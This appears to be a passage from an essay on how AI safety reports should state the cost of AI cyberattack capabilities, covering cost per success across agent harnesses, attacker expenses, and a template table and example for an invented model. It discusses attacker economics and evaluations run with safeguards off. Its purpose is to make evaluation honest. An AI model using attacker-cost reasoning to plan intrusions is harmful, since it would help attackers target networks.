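An evaluator who used only Cybench's agent would have reported a cost per success more than 11 times what an attacker could achieve with OpenCode. Ten tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but a gap this large would matter for any claim about what attackers can afford. Methods for saving tokens don't reliably close the gap. One of them made a fourth harness, Codex, both cheaper and more successful, but it raised EnIGMA's cost and lowered its success rate. A safety report should therefore give the cost in the cheapest harness tested, not an average over harnesses.

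An attacker who uses a stolen account pays nothing for tokens, so the dollar cost doesn't limit the attack. The attack still takes tokens and time, however, and the account may have usage limits or an owner who notices the bill. Evaluation reports should therefore include tokens and running time as well as dollars.

Other attackers may pay much more than the token cost. *Beyond Success Rate*, for instance, doesn't count servers, storage or staff time. In Anthropic's work on AES, researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the model's result and writing the paper. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would add $45,000 to the $100,000 spent on the model. An attacker doesn't need to write a paper, and some results are easy to check. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because researchers could run it from start to finish.

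These other expenses limit how much an attacker saves from cheaper tokens. If an operation costs $50,000 in staff and equipment and $1,000 in tokens, a 90% cut in token prices saves less than 2% of the total. The attacker saves much more if the agent replaces the staff. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Some versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But agents reported more flaws that weren't real than the professionals did, and someone has to check those reports.

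A low mean cost can also hide rare, expensive successes. Suppose 98 of 100 runs fail after spending $1 each and the other two succeed after spending $200 each. The mean cost is about $5, but a cap of $5 per run would have prevented both successes, and the cost per success is $249. In practice, AISI's agents solved some tasks only beyond 10 million tokens. Readers need to see the cost of the successful runs as well as the average over all runs.

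### What a safety report should state

METR (2026), in a note on metrics of model ability, points out that the score at very high spending is not well defined if the capability curve never plateaus. When a developer has set a danger threshold in advance, the spending needed to reach it is more useful, because readers can compare it with what an attacker could spend. If the model never reached the threshold, evaluators can report the largest budget tested and whether the score was still rising.

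The report should also give the following information.

| Information | What it lets readers judge |
|---|---|
| Number of runs and total spending, including searches that found nothing | What a success costs on average |
| Lowest cost per success, with its budget and harness | What a careful attacker might pay |
| Range of costs among successful runs | Whether successes were rare and expensive |
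| Tokens, hours and dollars, with the date of the prices | What the attack would cost later or on a stolen account |
| Staff time, experiments and equipment, or a statement that the cost excludes them | How much of the full cost the figure covers |
| Number of refusals, and whether safeguards were active | Whether the model could not do the task or would not |
| Whether failed attempts carried a penalty | How far retries would help in a real attack |

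In a safety report, missing usage records make an attack look cheaper than it is, which exaggerates the danger. Counting tokens twice makes it look more expensive, which can be falsely reassuring. The double counting in Arjmandi's experiment inflated one arm's cost almost eightfold. Anyone who claims that an attack is too expensive to worry about should first rule out double counting.

A report on an invented model could put most of this in one paragraph:

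With safeguards off and a limit of 100 million tokens, the model broke into the simulated networks in 12 of 200 runs. The 200 runs cost $9,000 in total, or $750 per success, and the successful runs cost between $35 and $180 each. Cost per success was lowest, at $600, with a limit of 40 million tokens, but the success rate was still rising at 100 million. Costs use prices from 1 December 2026 and exclude staff and servers. The networks had no active defenders.

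The mean cost in this example is $45 per run. A smaller budget lowers the cost per success, and a larger one would probably produce more successes, but the mean cost and the 6% success rate alone don't show either effect.
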